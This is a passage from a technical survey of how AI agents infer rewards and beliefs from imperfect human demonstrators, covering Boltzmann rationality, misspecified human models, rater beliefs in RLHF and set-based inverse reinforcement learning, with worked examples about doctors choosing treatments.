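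A record of what she has tried also helps. The agent can tell from the number of trials how far to trust her averages, but not which treatment she overrates. If the record includes outcomes, the agent can compute her averages itself and work out β from her choices.

Another test is to watch how the teacher's choices change after new experience. Suppose a doctor has seen A cure two of four patients and B five of ten, so both averages are 0.5 and she prescribes each half the time, whatever her β. A then cures a fifth patient, which raises its average to 0.6. If she now prescribes A to 73% of patients, β is 10, and if she prescribes it to 52.5%, β is 1. This assumes that she judges treatments by their averages and sees no further results while the agent counts her prescriptions.

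Observing a second person with the same goals in a different situation can also reduce the ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) studies optimal controllers whose actions affect the state linearly and whose reward is quadratic. Under certain conditions, observing two controllers that share a reward but differ in their dynamics or discount rate is enough to determine the reward up to a constant.

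### Inferring a person's beliefs

Some models treat a person's false beliefs separately from her other faults. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models people with false beliefs and people whose plans are inconsistent over time. Someone may walk to a bad restaurant because she doesn't know that a better one has opened, or eat a doughnut she had planned to avoid. The same action can imply different preferences, depending on which explanation the agent considers likely.

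Reddy and colleagues recover a person's internal model using tasks with known rewards. Their method could in principle estimate beliefs and rewards together, but they found that this usually made the correct beliefs too hard to learn.

Even when the agent knows the rewards, one task is not enough to identify a player's beliefs about what the buttons do. If the agent only sees her trying to land between two flags, it can explain everything she does by assuming she believes that any button will take her there. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different goals and require one set of beliefs to explain her actions in all of them. They also assume that she expects each button to have an effect that some button could really have, as if she had confused the buttons. Both changes made the estimates more accurate in simulations. With the learned beliefs, a standard algorithm could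 recover rewards from demonstrators who misunderstood the dynamics.

This method assumes that the person's beliefs stay fixed, so it doesn't suit someone who is still learning. Its choice formula also fixes β at 1. If the person's choices are noisier than this implies, the agent may mistake some of their slips for false beliefs.

### How a small modelling error can ruin the inference

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study how much a wrong model of the person distorts the inferred reward. They measure this error by the KL divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones. The agent chooses the reward parameter θ that makes the person's observed actions most probable under its model.

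Their first result is that an arbitrarily small modelling error can cause a huge reward error. In their example, an action is a number a between 0 and 1 with reward

a^θ · (1 − a)^(1−θ),

where θ is also between 0 and 1. High actions are best when θ is near 1, and low ones when it is near 0. The agent assumes Boltzmann choice with β = 1, observes the single action 0.99 and infers a θ near 1. (Hong and colleagues use an action of exactly 1, but the reward there is zero for every θ below 1, so the example doesn't quite work.)

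The real person follows the same formula, except that when θ is below 0.001, she multiplies the weight of actions in a tiny interval around 0.99 by a billion. If the interval is 10⁻¹² wide, she still picks an action in it only about once in 1,700 choices, and the KL divergence is only about 0.01. But an action of exactly 0.99 is far more probable when θ is near 0 than when it is near 1, so an agent with the right model that sees this action would infer a θ near 0.

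Hong and colleagues prove that a similar construction exists for every task with continuous actions, every assumed model and every finite dataset. They consider it unlikely in practice, because the person's peculiarity has to coincide exactly with the recorded actions. A typical sample of this person's choices also wouldn't contain those actions.

### When the error stays bounded

The second result rules out such sudden jumps by requiring strong log-concavity, which means that the log probability of any action, as a function of θ, must curve downward by at least some constant c. The condition can fail in ordinary tasks. In one of Hong and colleagues' gridworlds, going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between, so seeing someone go up supports two separate ranges of θ.

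With unlimited data, the proof is short. Call the negative log probability of an observed action its surprise. Under the agent's model, the average surprise at the true parameter θ* exceeds the lowest value any model could achieve by exactly the KL divergence. The agent picks the parameter θ̃ with the lowest average surprise under its own model, so θ* can be worse than θ̃ by at most the KL divergence. But log-concavity makes the surprise rise by at least c/2 times the squared distance from θ̃. Therefore

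‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence.

Hong and colleagues also assume log-concavity for the person's real policy, but this version needs it only for the agent's model.

Suppose the true gap between two treatments is 0.1 and the doctor knows it, but her β is 5 and the agent assumes 10. She prescribes A 62% of the time, so the agent infers a gap of 0.05. The KL divergence is about 0.028. If the agent considers only gaps between −0.1 and 0.1, c is about 20 and the theorem limits the error to 0.053, close to the actual error of 0.05. But if it considers gaps between −1 and 1, c falls to 0.0045 and the limit rises to 3.5, which exceeds any possible error. The limit is loose because some choices are almost certain at those gaps, as in the earlier bound for a teacher who is still learning.

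The agent can't tell from the prescriptions how small the KL divergence is. In this example, its wrong model predicts a 62% share for A, which is exactly the observed share. A bounded error also needn't be small. If the doctor has a β of 10 but wrongly believes that B is better by 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.46 and the limit on the error is 0.22. The agent's error is 0.2, enough to make it choose the wrong treatment.

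For beliefs about dynamics, Hong and colleagues bound the KL divergence by

2|A|·R_max·Δ/(1 − γ)²,

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward and Δ is the largest error in the believed transition probabilities. If Δ shrinks as 1/√n after n trials of everything, the bound on the reward error shrinks only as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much experience. This is probably too pessimistic, because for small errors the KL divergence shrinks with the square of Δ.

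In experiments by Hong and colleagues, the squared reward error grew less than proportionally with the KL divergence. They simulated demonstrators who underestimated random slips in a gridworld, planned short-sightedly, misjudged the controls in Lunar Lander or had only partly learned the game. They also collected play from ten people and trained a policy to imitate it. The inferred reward improved as the agent's model moved from near-optimal play towards this policy. These results are encouraging about small mistakes in the agent's model, but the agent had to infer only one number in each task, such as the position of the landing pad.

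### Measured and assumed rationality

Many systems set β to 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) instead measure it in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They ask the person to pursue a goal the agent already knows, and choose the β that makes her responses most probable. The agent then uses this value to infer an unknown goal.

In gridworld simulations, Ghosal and colleagues tested demonstrations, comparisons and decisions about when to stop a robot. Each person gave five responses for each of four known reward functions and five more for the unknown one. When the responses were very noisy, using the fitted β led to much lower regret than assuming β = 1 and worked nearly as well as using the true value.

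Overestimating β was worse than underestimating it. Suppose the agent knows that two treatments differ by 0.1 but not which is better, and the rushed doctor's first prescription is the worse one. If the agent assumes β = 50, it becomes 99.3% confident in the wrong treatment. With β = 1, its confidence is only 52.5%, and later prescriptions can easily reverse it. Ghosal and colleagues show that when a choice loses an amount d, its probability under the true reward is at most exp(−βd), so an agent that assumes too high a β can reject the true reward because of one mistake.

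When the person is perfect, the true reward isn't always a most probable explanation of her choices, although they also claim that it is for any assumed β. If she always picks A and its true advantage is 0.1, an advantage of 1 fits her choices better under every finite β above zero. The agent still picks A, but it may give up too much of something else to get it. The experiments are better evidence than this claim for preferring a low β. The newer *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested all combinations of four true and assumed values in gridworlds, and also found that a slight underestimate seemed safer.

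A fitted β can partly compensate for some systematic mistakes. It reduced regret when people were short-sighted or fixated on the most intense moment of an experience. But it didn't help when people overestimated the chance of good or bad outcomes. Their fitted β varied from one reward function to another, and in extreme cases no Boltzmann teacher with any of the candidate rewards behaved similarly. This matters for limited exploration, which also produces wrong beliefs about outcomes. Even a good fit wasn't always enough, because extremely short-sighted people behaved almost the same under every reward.

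When β is low, a comparison can be more informative than a demonstration, because a teacher demonstrating at random has many uninformative actions to choose from, while a comparison can limit her to two options that matter. An agent that chooses its own questions therefore needs β both to decide what to ask and to interpret the answer.

Ghosal and colleagues asked seven people to each give five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. Slippery controls made the demonstrations difficult. The researchers fitted β on four of the reward functions and tested it on the fifth. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations, made no difference for comparisons and helped most when the agent chose between the two types of feedback. But some bad demonstrations may have come from slips and others from misunderstanding the controls, and a single β combines both. The method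 also depends on people being able to adopt an invented goal.

### What raters believe about the agent

A person who compares two clips may judge what the agent would do next as well as what it did. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* by Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A rater who expects perfect driving prefers the cliff road, even if the trained car will sometimes swerve. If she prefers the inland road, the agent can't tell whether she values caution or doubts its driving.

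Dandekar and colleagues define an ideal belief as one that leads raters to give the preferences that produce the best trained policy. If a rater's estimate of one action's long-run value differs from this ideal by δ, training on her preferences reduces the expected return by at most

δ/(1 − γ).

With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that is 10, out of a possible 100 if rewards are at most 1. The theorem assumes noiseless comparisons of single steps and a policy that follows every preference. When the rater makes several errors, Dandekar and colleagues replace δ with the largest one. But a rater may both underrate the best action and overrate another, so the usual argument gives twice that amount.

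They then simulated an agent that acted at random with a fixed probability in a gridworld with a cliff. The raters assumed a value for this probability, which could be wrong. The table shows the agent's average return after training.

| Raters' assumption | Actual 0% random | Actual 10% | Actual 30% | Actual 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% random | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
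| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Correct beliefs gave the best result in three of the four columns. But doubting a perfect agent reduced its return by at least 4.4, while assuming an imperfect agent was perfect reduced it by at most about 1.1 compared with the correct belief. This experiment therefore gives modest support for telling raters about an agent's weaknesses.

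Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether such beliefs influence real people. Some participants first watched a car drive safely, some watched it crash, and a control group saw neither video. All then compared 15 pairs of legal driving clips, each with a faster and a more cautious option. After quality checks, 46 people remained in each group, and the analysis included only answers they gave with extreme confidence. Those who had seen the crash preferred caution more than those who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. A randomly chosen person from the crash group would be more cautious than one from the safe-driving group about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

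### Assuming only a distance from optimal

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid a probability model of the person altogether. For each demonstrator k, someone states an upper limit εₖ on how far her behaviour falls below optimal. The agent keeps every reward function r for which

best possible return under r − demonstrator k's return under r ≤ εₖ,

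and then intersects these sets across all demonstrators. Like a corruption budget, the limit covers any kind of mistake. It also depends on the scale of the rewards, which Kim and colleagues fix by making the rewards of all actions in all states sum to 1.

Suppose the true rewards are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The inexperienced doctor always prescribes B and loses 0.2, while the rushed doctor prescribes A 73% of the time and loses 0.054. If the stated limits equal these losses, the inexperienced doctor's behaviour implies that A can be better by at most 0.2. The rushed doctor's behaviour implies the same, and also that B can be better by at most 0.074. The set still contains the true rewards, but it also contains some under which B is better. More prescriptions from the rushed doctor don't change this, because the method doesn't use the fact that her slips are random.

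Adding demonstrators can only shrink the set of possible reward functions, and they help most when they know different things. Kim and colleagues prove that the set can become nearly exact even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided two conditions hold. For every reward function that makes truly optimal behaviour suboptimal by more than δ, there must be a demonstrator whose limit helps to exclude it. That limit must also be within δ of that demonstrator's actual loss under some reward function that makes the truly optimal behaviour optimal.

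The test used a 20 × 20 gridworld with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. The table shows how far the truly optimal behaviour fell short of the optimum under the learned reward, with a stated limit of 0.1 for every demonstrator. The standard maximum-entropy method assumes Boltzmann choice, here with β = 1.

| Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Intersected sets | 0.389 | 0.043 |
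| Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The maximum-entropy method barely improved because it favoured whatever most demonstrators did, and only a minority used each shortcut. In a similar test with a language model, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. The learned scores ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time with all five demonstrators, up from 64% with one. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, worse than guessing. The demonstrators in both tests were ignorant rather than noisy, and some knew what others did not. Twenty people who all missed the same shortcut would have given the agent no evidence of it.

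The agent still has to choose one reward function from the set. Kim and colleagues choose the one under which the demonstrators, on average, outperform a weak baseline policy by the most. In the example with two doctors, 63.5% of all prescriptions are for B, so with random prescribing as the baseline, this rule selects a reward function under which B is better. The rule fails here because it relies on the demonstrators doing at least as well as the baseline, and the two doctors together do worse than random prescribing.

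If a stated limit is too high, it excludes too little, and a limit of 1 excludes nothing. If it is too low, it can exclude the truth. For example, if someone states a limit of zero for the inexperienced doctor, the agent concludes that B is at least as good as A. The rushed doctor's prescriptions don't contradict this, because her limit allows B to be slightly better. The set therefore isn't empty, and the agent gets no warning.

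Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits when the true distances are unknown, then lowering them while checking performance on separate validation data. If the doctors who supplied those data also gave up on A too early, the check won't reveal the mistake.
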